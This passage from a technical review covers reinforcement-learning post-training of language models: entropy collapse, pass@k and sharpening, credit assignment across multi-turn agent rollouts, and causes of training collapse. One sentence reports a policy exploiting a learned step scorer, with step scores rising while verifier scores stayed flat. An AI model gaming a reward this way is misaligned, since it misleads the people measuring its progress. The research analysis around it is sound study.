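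A token can score high by being likely in a good answer or rare in a bad one, but the highest scores must come from rare tokens because a likely token's score is limited. Its log-probability can exceed the average by no more than the average entropy, and no advantage in a group of eight exceeds 2.65. At an average entropy of 0.5, a likely token therefore scores at most about 1.3. Much of the two methods' effect is to stop training from making rare tokens in wrong answers even rarer.

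The main test trained two Qwen models on DAPO's mathematics questions. These are the plain means of the seven published benchmark scores, which differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GRPO with DAPO's higher upper bound | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

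When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times higher. KL-Cov's gain on the larger model is substantial, but from a weak starting point. It reached 36.8% on AIME 2024, whereas DAPO's full recipe, which allowed answers 2.5 times as long, reached 50% on a Qwen model of the same size.

### Five runs of a search agent

In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports trying several remedies on an agent that searches for information over several turns before answering a question. The agent used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its five versions came from separate training runs.

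| Version | Entropy control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps, and learning stalled |
| v2 and v3 | Entropy bonus | Collapse with a small bonus; explosion and incoherent text with a large one |
| v4 | DAPO's higher upper bound | The collapse came later |
| v5 | The higher bound and Clip-Cov | Entropy swung less and less, then drifted from about 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750 |

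Verma and Cui et al. agree that an entropy bonus is hard to tune. Cui et al. did find a setting that kept entropy steady, so Verma's conclusion that no stable setting exists is too strong as a general rule. Verma's reason is that the bonus is constant while the pressure towards collapse changes during training. In v5, accuracy kept rising as entropy slowly fell. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA, two question-answering benchmarks.

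These runs are a useful case history but weak evidence for Clip-Cov. One author ran them on one or a few GPUs, mostly with one random seed per setting, and the published curves interpolate between logged points. The agent's reward also changed during development, so entropy control may not explain every difference between versions. The early scores came from about 36 questions, with a margin of error of ±16 points, and the best of them dropped by 7 to 11 points when measured on 500 questions. Version 5 remained the best, but two evaluations put its average at 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not settled which is right.

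Entropy alone was also an unreliable sign of how well training was going. A later run collapsed despite using Clip-Cov, with answers becoming very short, while some runs with low entropy kept improving. Verma therefore advises checking entropy alongside validation accuracy.

### pass@k and the case for sharpening

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

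1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 2%. Its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@256 is 99.7%. If RL changes the two rates to 90% and 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 51%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models from several families had higher pass@k than their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models also already gave fairly high probability to the RL-trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues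 conclude that RL sharpens the base model by concentrating probability on solutions it already has. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new solutions.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the RL-trained model. The AIME sample is very small, but lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success on GSM8K.

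Other experiments suggest that RL changes little of what a model writes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) sampled text from a base model and substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the RL gain. Forcing the answer to open with "Alright" recovered 35% by itself. The combined model had a higher pass@256 than the RL-trained model, so it achieved most of the accuracy gain without the loss of variety.

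In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts per problem solved all 29 GSM8K problems that RL appeared to have fixed. But GSM8K is easy, so the result is weak evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability. The same study found that longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

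Coverage, the share of problems solved within many attempts, doesn't always shrink. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. Pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret these gains as sharpening, partly because simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity became no better at detecting reasoning mistakes.

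### Which errors GRPO removes

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits the errors of a single answer into four layers, according to what would remove them. The first layer disappears if the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, drops from 1.0 to 0.6. The second disappears with a majority vote over 16 answers. In the third, a right answer is among the 16 but loses the vote. In the fourth, all 16 are wrong. With majority-vote accuracy written as maj@16, the four layers add up exactly to the total error:

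1 − pass@1 at 1.0 = (pass@1 at 0.6 − pass@1 at 1.0) + (maj@16 − pass@1 at 0.6) + (pass@16 − maj@16) + (1 − pass@16).

Fan measured the layers on the 500 problems of MATH-500, before and after training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 150 steps.

| Layer | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removed by a lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| 2. Removed by a majority vote | 16.5% | 11.1% |
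| 3. Right answer sampled but outvoted | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| 4. Right answer never sampled | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total error | 61.2% | 48.6% |

The whole improvement came from the first two layers, neither of which requires knowing the right answer. Lowering the temperature alone raised the untrained model from 38.8% to 51.5%, slightly above the trained model's 51.4% at a temperature of 1.0. The sharpening account fits well for this model and this length of training. The growth of the third layer is less certain, since 1.2 points correspond to only six problems.

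Fan traces the pattern to the training objective. Let q(a) be the probability that the policy's final answer is a, and a* the right answer. Then

pass@1 = q(a*) = ½ [ 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)² ] + ½ Σ q(a)².

The expression in brackets is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. Its average is highest when the forecast matches the true frequencies. The last term is half the probability that two samples from the policy give the same answer, and it grows as the policy concentrates on any answer, right or wrong.

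The two terms conflict when the policy can't tell certain problems apart. Suppose the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. A policy that always answers A has a pass@1 of 70%, while one that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Maximising pass@1 therefore eliminates B, although the mixed policy would almost always produce B at least once in 16 attempts. The identity holds for any policy, so we can't use it to estimate how common such problems are. On a single problem the terms don't conflict, because both are highest when the policy always gives the right answer.

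The proposed remedy, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), removes the agreement term for most of training. It subtracts from each answer's reward the share of the group's other answers that agree with it. If a group of eight has two right answers, four identical wrong ones and two wrong ones that each appear once, their rewards become 0.86, −0.43 and 0, so training discourages the most common mistake most strongly. Fan has tested PSPO only in simulations. In one, where the policy learned to distinguish problems ten times more slowly than it learned shared habits, the first stage of PSPO reached a pass@16 of 97.8%, against 86.6% for GRPO. Its pass@1 was lower, at 72.3% against 76.9%.

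### When coverage widens

Other papers disagree, reporting that RL can reach solutions the base model practically never finds. *ProRL* (2025) found wider coverage after prolonged training. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models as k increased. However, it tested only up to k = 16, below the values at which Yue and colleagues saw most base models catch up.

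In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used many more answers per problem (1,024). They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics with GRPO for 200 steps.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@1024, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
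| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

The apparent contradiction in the AIME results comes from four questions. The trained model failed two 2024 questions that the base model had solved, and solved two 2025 questions that the base model had not. Three of these four changes depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The fourth was a geometry question that the base model never solved and the trained model solved 24 times.

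The BoxNet results are stronger evidence that coverage can widen. With 64 attempts, the trained model nearly matched what the base model achieved with 1,024. Adding programming problems to the training raised Pass@1024 on BoxNet further, to 67.0%, but lowered it slightly on CodeContests, to 60.5%. Of the 377 CodeContests problems, 22 became unsolved, partly offset by 12 that became solvable. The base model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of its 1,024 attempts, so rare successes can't explain that loss. After training, every program the model wrote for that problem was too slow.

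Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to classify the solution methods in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers. Some of these methods were probably not new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

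Their mathematical model explains how coverage can rise or fall even if the policy learns no new strategies. In this model, the policy chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and RL changes only how often it chooses each one. If a valid strategy's probability rises from 0.02% to 0.5%, the chance of seeing it in 1,024 attempts rises from 19% to 99%. The reverse change can make a solvable problem appear unsolvable. Pass@k at large k therefore depends mostly on problems whose success rate is around 1/k.

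Wider coverage at 1,024 attempts thus refutes the claim that RL always narrows what a model can solve, but it doesn't prove the model has learned a new method. A base model gives every possible text some probability, so whether it could already produce a solution depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Fan places the limit at answers that never appear in the samples, since GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every answer in a group is wrong. But a solution absent from 16 samples may still turn up during a long training run, and GRPO can then make it common. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar middle position, that RL mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

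## Assigning credit across many turns

GRPO can make a rare success common, but in a long task it provides no way to identify which part of an attempt earned the reward. An agent that repairs software may read files, run tests and edit code for dozens of turns before a test suite scores the result. Credit assignment means determining which turns, or tokens within them, were responsible for the score.

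### What a multi-turn rollout contains

In each turn the model writes an output, and a tool, an environment or a user replies. If l_k is the model's output in turn k and f_k the reply, a rollout of K turns is

y = (l₁, f₁, l₂, f₂, …, l_K, f_K).

The model reads the earlier outputs and replies before it writes l_k. In the simplest setup, a single reward arrives after the last turn.

The trainer leaves the replies out of the loss. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum of two parts:

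log P(y | x) = Σ log π(l_k | earlier text) + Σ log P_env(f_k | earlier events).

Only the probabilities of the model's own tokens depend on its weights, so the tool replies contribute nothing to the policy gradient. If the trainer included them anyway, a success would train the model to predict the text of a web page it had visited, and a failure would make that text less likely. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses an objective that, like most others, uses tool output as context for later turns but sums over only the model's own tokens.

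The model also sees only part of the environment's state. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives the examples of a database that shows only the results of a query and a web page with hidden session data. A failed action may therefore have been the best choice given what the agent knew, or a sensible attempt to find out more. The survey also compares typical lengths:

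| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In one SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

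### One advantage for every turn

Plain GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so an agent that finds the faulty function in turn 3 but writes a bad patch in turn 60 becomes less likely to do either. In successful attempts, bad actions are reinforced along with good ones. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined successful ALFWorld trajectories from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. They classed 41.6% of the actions, all of which GRPO reinforced, as unreasonable because they matched no valid step in a graph of known solutions.

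These errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts. Suppose a policy takes a certain step half the time and succeeds in 60% of attempts with it and 40% without it. With mean-centred rewards, a success has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. The step's average advantage is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so training reinforces it on average, even though it discourages the step in 40% of the rollouts that contain it. But the advantage has a standard deviation of 0.49 across these rollouts, so it takes roughly 100 of them before the average is two standard errors above zero. A step that makes no difference to the outcome gets equally large updates in random directions.

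A shared advantage is correct on average but noisy. Zhang suggests that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but also warns that length alone does not determine how much worse it gets.

### Counting trajectories or counting turns

When rollouts in a group have different numbers of turns, the group mean and standard deviation depend on what the trainer counts as one sample. For example, a group might contain two rollouts, a success in 2 turns with a reward of 1 and a failure in 8 turns with a reward of 0. If each trajectory counts once, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1.

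Some trainers copy each trajectory's reward to all its turns before normalising. The group then has ten rewards, two of 1 and eight of 0. The mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and the advantages are

(1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2 and (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5.

With the turn-weighted mean, the advantages sum to zero over turns, since 2 × 2 − 8 × 0.5 = 0. With the usual method they sum to 2 − 8 = −6, so a long failure dominates the update if every turn has equal weight. In a very large group, either mean is nearly constant, and both are valid baselines. In a small group, the turn-weighted mean depends heavily on the reward of the longest rollout.

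### How training can turn against tools

Balancing credit across turns does not balance it across tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO's mathematics questions, with code execution as a tool and advantages normalised by turns. Its accuracy first rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to execute.

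The paper's explanation starts from the sum of the advantages on tool-call tokens in a group with both right and wrong answers. Divided by the number of generated tokens N, this sum is

C_tool = (Mσ / N) · (m₊ − m₋),

where M is the number of turns in the group, σ is the standard deviation over turns, and m₊ and m₋ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in right and wrong trajectories. The sum is negative whenever wrong trajectories contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most trajectories are right.

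Suppose that in the group of two, each call takes 100 tokens, the successful attempt makes one call and the failed attempt makes seven. The successful attempt averages 50 tool-call tokens per turn and the failed attempt averages 87.5. The advantages on these tokens sum to 100 × 2 − 700 × 0.5 = −150.

Retries make this imbalance more likely. Models tend to call a tool again after a failed call, and on MATH all four models in the paper retried more often in trajectories that ended in a wrong answer. Even a successful retry receives a negative advantage if the final answer is wrong. Giving every token equal weight, as DAPO does, adds to the effect because wrong trajectories are often long. Switching from equal weight per trajectory to equal weight per token turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

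Whether a negative sum makes tool calls less likely depends on how calling the tool compares with the alternatives, because in a failed trajectory, whatever the model writes instead of a call gets the same negative advantage. The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), provides more direct evidence. If the mean advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative, TACA adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the mean to zero. In the example, +2 becomes about +2.19 and −0.5 becomes −0.31. TACA also rewards the choice between using a tool and answering directly, according to which scored better on the same prompt, and it trains the model on tool calls stored from earlier correct trajectories.

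Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Without the shift in advantages, the smaller model reached 30.3%. The negative credit therefore seems to reduce accuracy, although removing either of the other two parts lowered it by about as much.

### Rewards for individual turns

Where a program can check an intermediate result, the trainer can reward that turn directly. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, call their version MT-GRPO. (*When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses the same name for plain GRPO normalised by turns.) At each turn before the last, MT-GRPO samples a group of outputs from the same state and normalises their turn rewards into an intermediate advantage, A^I. The final rewards give an outcome advantage, A^O. Turn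 k then receives

A_k = A^I_k + α · A^I_{k+1} + … + α^(K−k) · A^O,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count. Suppose a search finds the right passage, so that A^I = +1, but the answer is wrong, so that A^O = −1. With α = 0.5, the search turn gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the answer turn gets −1. Plain GRPO would have punished both equally.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that searched Wikipedia once and then answered a TriviaQA question. They rewarded the search turn for a successful call and for its results.

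| Reward | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0% |
| Search and answer rewards merged into one score | 33% |
| Separate rewards for each turn | 50% |

The run with only a final reward stopped using the tool, which makes it a poor baseline. The other two runs used the same kinds of reward but assigned them differently, so the 17-point gap between them is better evidence for turn-level credit.

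MT-GRPO branches at every turn, so a task with K turns needs G^(K−1) rollouts. With G = 8, two turns need 8 rollouts and five turns need 4,096. All rollouts in a group must also have the same number of turns. *MTDrive* (2026), which trains a driving model, avoids the branching by comparing the same turn across ordinary rollouts, although those turns may follow different histories. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses ordinary rollouts, and credits each turn with its own reward plus discounted rewards from later turns.

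Intermediate steps often cannot be checked, because the value of a search query or a click depends on what follows. A learned model can score these steps, but the policy may exploit it. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports a case in which step scores rose while verifier scores stayed flat.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Different rollouts of the same task often pass through the same situation, which allows a local comparison without extra sampling. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses this in a method called GiGPO. It finds states that occur more than once in a group's rollouts and compares the actions taken there. In the notation of *State2State* (2026), the advantage of an action a_t in trajectory τ is

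A(a_t) = A^E(τ) + ω · A^S(a_t),

where A^E is the ordinary trajectory advantage and ω sets the weight of the step advantage A^S. The trainer computes A^S from the action's return, the reward that follows it, using the mean and standard deviation of returns from the same state.

Suppose four rollouts reach the same closed cupboard. Two open it and succeed, and two walk away and fail. With returns of 1 and 0, opening the cupboard gets a step advantage of +1 under GiGPO, and walking away gets −1. If every rollout that reaches some other state fails, the step advantages there are all zero, so actions taken after a fatal mistake receive no extra penalty. But a good step in a failed rollout also has a return of zero, and GiGPO can offset this only on average, when other rollouts take the same step and succeed.

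The method depends on states that recur and on a rule for recognising them. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) defines this rule as a function that decides whether two states are equivalent. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred across trajectories. Early in training, many groups of matching states were large because the agent kept returning to the same dead ends. Later, most groups contained six to eight visits, about one for each of the eight rollouts. Exact repeats should be much rarer in open-ended search or programming, where the state includes long free text.

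GiGPO's gains over GRPO differ widely between tests. Ding and colleagues compared the two methods, and so did *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *CAPO*'s ALFWorld scores below are for unseen tasks. All the scores are success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Test | ALFWorld, GRPO → GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO → GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3% → 90.1% | 57.0% → 64.3% |
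| Ding and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 93.8% | 67.7% → 70.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.4% → 69.4% | 36.2% → 41.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 74.6% → 79.1% | 44.2% → 50.0% |

GiGPO helped on WebShop in every case, but its effect on ALFWorld ranged from a 20-point gain to a six-point loss. That loss is larger than the spread between seeds, so the benefit probably depends on the model and training setup as well as the task.

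### Bringing back the value model

The value model, or critic, that GRPO removed suits multi-turn tasks better than single answers, because it can make predictions right after the environment replies. *Turn-PPO* (2025) therefore brings back a learned critic at the level of turns. According to Zhang, this improved stability and final performance over ordinary PPO on WebShop and Sokoban puzzles.

Wang and colleagues' method, Critic-Guided Action-Aligned Policy Optimization (CAPO), treats the model's complete output in one turn as one action. If V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before action t, and r_t is any reward for the action, then

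δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

Here γ discounts later rewards and λ has the same role as in PPO. The value after the last action is zero.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the start and 0.8 after a good search, but the answer is wrong and receives a reward of 0. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the search gets an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and the answer gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. With λ = 1, the search gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the answer's advantage is unchanged. Wang and colleagues used λ = 1, so the critic in their experiments served mainly as a baseline that changes with the state, and a good step in a failed attempt could receive a negative advantage, though one smaller in magnitude than that of the mistake that followed.

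Discounting per action instead of per token also preserves more of the final reward. On WebShop, the version with token-level advantages and γ = 0.99 wrote about 248 tokens per trajectory, so a reward at the end is worth 0.99^248, or about 8% of its value, at the first token. The same discount applied over the roughly five actions in a trajectory leaves about 95%.

| γ | WebShop score, token-level advantages | WebShop score, action-level advantages |
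|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| 0.99 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| 0.95 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

The two differ by only about one point without discounting, so avoiding the decay over tokens accounts for much of the advantage at lower values of γ.

CAPO also uses one importance ratio per action. GSPO averages over tokens, which makes long outputs less likely to reach the clipping bounds. For an action of L tokens, CAPO instead subtracts the batch average from each token's log-ratio, divides the sum of the differences by √L, and adds the average back. Because the sum of L independent fluctuations has a spread proportional to √L, actions of different lengths should then reach the bounds about equally often. When both versions used action-level advantages, replacing token ratios with this ratio raised success on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 84.3% to 92.9%. A sizeable part of CAPO's gain therefore comes from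 the update rule rather than better credit assignment.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 86.6% of unseen ALFWorld tasks and 58.2% of WebShop tasks, about eight points more than GiGPO on each. It also led on question answering and on searching for academic papers, where GiGPO has fewer identical states to compare. However, updating the critic took 101 of the 190 seconds in each training step, time that GRPO would not need.

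### Measuring progress against known solutions

Ding and colleagues avoid a critic by comparing each action with a graph of successful solutions. Their method, Progress-Aware Advantage Shaping (ProAS), starts from the benchmark's official annotations and adds new solutions that the policy finds during training. An action is reasonable if it matches a valid step in the graph. It advances progress if it also leads to a state that the trajectory has not visited before. ProAS then changes the trajectory advantage A as follows:

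- If A is positive, unreasonable actions get zero and the others keep A.
- If A is negative, action t gets A · D_t / D̄, where D_t is the number of actions from t onwards that make no progress and D̄ is the average of D_t over the trajectory.

Suppose a failed attempt consists of one useful action and three that make no progress. The values of D are 3, 3, 2 and 1, which average 2.25. If A = −1, the four actions get about −1.33, −1.33, −0.89 and −0.44. The useful action is punished as much as the first mistake, and more than under plain GRPO.

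The case for this rule is that early mistakes cause later ones. Ding and colleagues inserted four unreasonable actions into the history of an otherwise clean ALFWorld attempt. Success over 50 continuations fell from 82% to 58%, although the environment's state was the same. They also took a failed attempt, forbade one of its original actions at a time, and let the agent continue from there. Success was 24% when the forbidden action had originally been followed by 47 unproductive actions, 16% when it had been followed by 23, 10% by 11 and zero by 4. Each test used a single trajectory, and in the second test an agent that resumed earlier also had more steps left to recover.

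With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding ProAS to GRPO raised success from 70.3% to 87.0% on ALFWorld and from 57.0% to 64.6% on WebShop. Removing only the change to failed attempts left ALFWorld success at 83.3%, so most of the gain came from no longer rewarding unreasonable actions in successful attempts. Not penalising reasonable actions in failed attempts, the most direct response to the complaint about plain GRPO, lowered success to 72.9%, probably because valid actions can still repeat in a loop, which this variant never penalises.

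ProAS uses information that plain GRPO doesn't, since its graph begins with correct solutions. It still reached 83.6% success on ALFWorld with a graph generated by a 7-billion-parameter model, but random labels cut success to about 48%. It added much less when combined with GiGPO, 1.8 points on ALFWorld with the smaller model and 0.5 with the larger, which suggests that the two methods correct many of the same errors.

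### Replaying a decision

We can measure an action's contribution more directly by going back and trying a different action. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this for an agent that searches for evidence, reads it and checks claims. They save the state of the tools before each decision. To test a decision, they restore that state twice, once to run the original action and once to run an alternative, and let the same frozen policy finish both attempts. The difference in final score, D, is a noisy measurement of the original action's credit.

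Replaying every decision would cost too much, so a second model predicts the credit d of each action and the trainer replays only a random selection. If it selects an action with probability q, the estimate is

d + (D − d) / q if it replays the action, and d if it does not.

For example, if the true average credit is 0.5, the prediction is 0.2 and q = 0.25, the estimate is 0.2 three-quarters of the time and averages 0.2 + (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.25 = 1.4 otherwise. The overall average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.5, so the correction removes the predictor's error on average but occasionally produces large values. The alternative action must depend only on what came before the decision. If it depended on the action the policy chose, it would no longer be a valid baseline and could reverse the direction of training.

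A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached both a correct answer and complete evidence on 56.7% of HotpotQA questions and 36.8% of MuSiQue questions. Both benchmarks require linking several facts. Ordinary training with the same limit on generated tokens scored 4.9 and 5.8 points lower. Using the same replays without statistically correcting for skipped decisions scored 4.2 and 3.9 points lower, so replay alone helped little.

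The method needs an environment that the trainer can restore. *TrajEvolve* (2026), which also tests whether individual steps were necessary, points out that ALFWorld, WebShop and many programming tasks allow this because the same actions always lead to the same state. A live website or a conversation with a person usually can't be restored. The model's internal state is also hard to reproduce exactly. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) distinguishes giving the model the earlier text again from resuming its original internal state. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes the resulting difference as close to zero on average, so it should add more noise than bias to the credit estimates.

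### When text logs leave the sign of credit open

Some methods skip the replay and ask a language model to judge a finished trajectory. Zhang proves that the text of past attempts can be insufficient to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a tool is in one of two hidden modes, each half the time, and the visible text is the same in both. The logs contain action A whenever the tool is in mode 1 and action B whenever it is in mode 2, and every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds fit these logs:

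| Hidden mode | Action in the log | Reward | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, always choosing A would succeed every time and always choosing B would succeed half the time, so the credit of A relative to B is +½. In world 2, the success rates are reversed, so the credit is −½. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can tell them apart, however many attempts it examines.

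The proof relies on actions that depend on the hidden mode. Logs can contain such actions when they come from people who could see more than the log records, or from agents whose full context nobody saved. A policy that samples its actions from the recorded text alone would choose each action at the same rate in both modes, apart from chance, so its average rewards would show which action was better. GRPO normally samples its own rollouts this way, so the result does not undermine its policy gradient. The result applies to credit estimates from incomplete logs, where a trainer would have to restore the hidden mode and try both actions to determine the sign of the credit.

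## How multi-turn training collapses

Poor credit assignment slows an agent's learning, but many multi-turn runs fail outright. The reward rises for tens or hundreds of training steps, then drops, sometimes to zero, and rarely recovers. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may act in the same run.

### The echo trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO and GRPO on four simple tasks. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters played Sokoban, Frozen Lake (crossing a slippery grid) and Bandit (choosing between two options with uncertain payoffs), and a 3-billion-parameter model used WebShop. On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed, later with PPO than with GRPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was steadier than PPO. Both algorithms worked on WebShop, where the untrained model already earned a high reward.

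Early rollouts on Bandit contained varied reasoning about what the options' names implied, but late ones repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this the echo trap. A phrase that happens to earn a reward fills more of the next batch of training data, and the agent stops exploring. Bandit takes only one turn, so this example doesn't show that the trap is specific to multi-turn training. The trap closely resembles the entropy collapse seen in single-turn training.

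The remedy, StarPO-S, ranks starting states by the standard deviation of their rewards and trains only on those with the highest. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards only groups whose rewards are all equal, whereas this filter also discards groups whose rewards differ slightly. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the rollouts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The filter helped GRPO less.

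The filter doesn't stop reasoning from getting shorter. In Sokoban, the agent's reasoning shrank from 307 tokens per turn to 90 over 200 steps. An agent trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one trained with it, so long reasoning earned little extra reward.

### Reasoning that ignores the prompt

In a follow-up, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure that entropy can't detect. If X is the text the model has read and Z the reasoning it writes, then

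H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The researchers use the term template collapse for reasoning that varies but does not depend on the input. H(Z | X) measures how varied the reasoning Z is for one input X, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. If a policy picks one of four stock passages at random for every prompt, H(Z | X) is log 4, or about 1.39, which looks healthy, but I(X; Z) is zero.

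To detect templated reasoning, the trainer computes the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch and counts how often the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. With eight prompts, pure templates would score 12.5%, the same as chance. In the reported runs, this score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, a related measure had a modest correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

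The proposed cause is that the reward contributes less to the update when a prompt's rollouts score alike, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus have the same strength on every prompt. To test this, the researchers trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts, sorted by reward variance. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This confirms that agents learn more from prompts with varied rewards, but not that the KL and entropy terms create the templates. Changing the strength of those terms mostly altered entropy and had much less effect on how far the reasoning depended on the prompt.

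Keeping only the highest-variance prompts, which together accounted for up to 90% of the batch's total variance, raised GRPO's success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%. Another filter, which kept every prompt but only its best and worst rollouts, raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 16.8%. Measured input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so success and input dependence don't always rise together.

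### Turns that produce neither code nor an answer

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, studied models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained smoothly with one turn, but with several turns its gradients spiked and its accuracy collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the tool's output, which differs from the model's pre-training text. After reading this output, the model more often samples tokens to which it gives a low probability. Those tokens become part of the next turn's context and make the problem worse, and in one example the fourth turn was nonsense.

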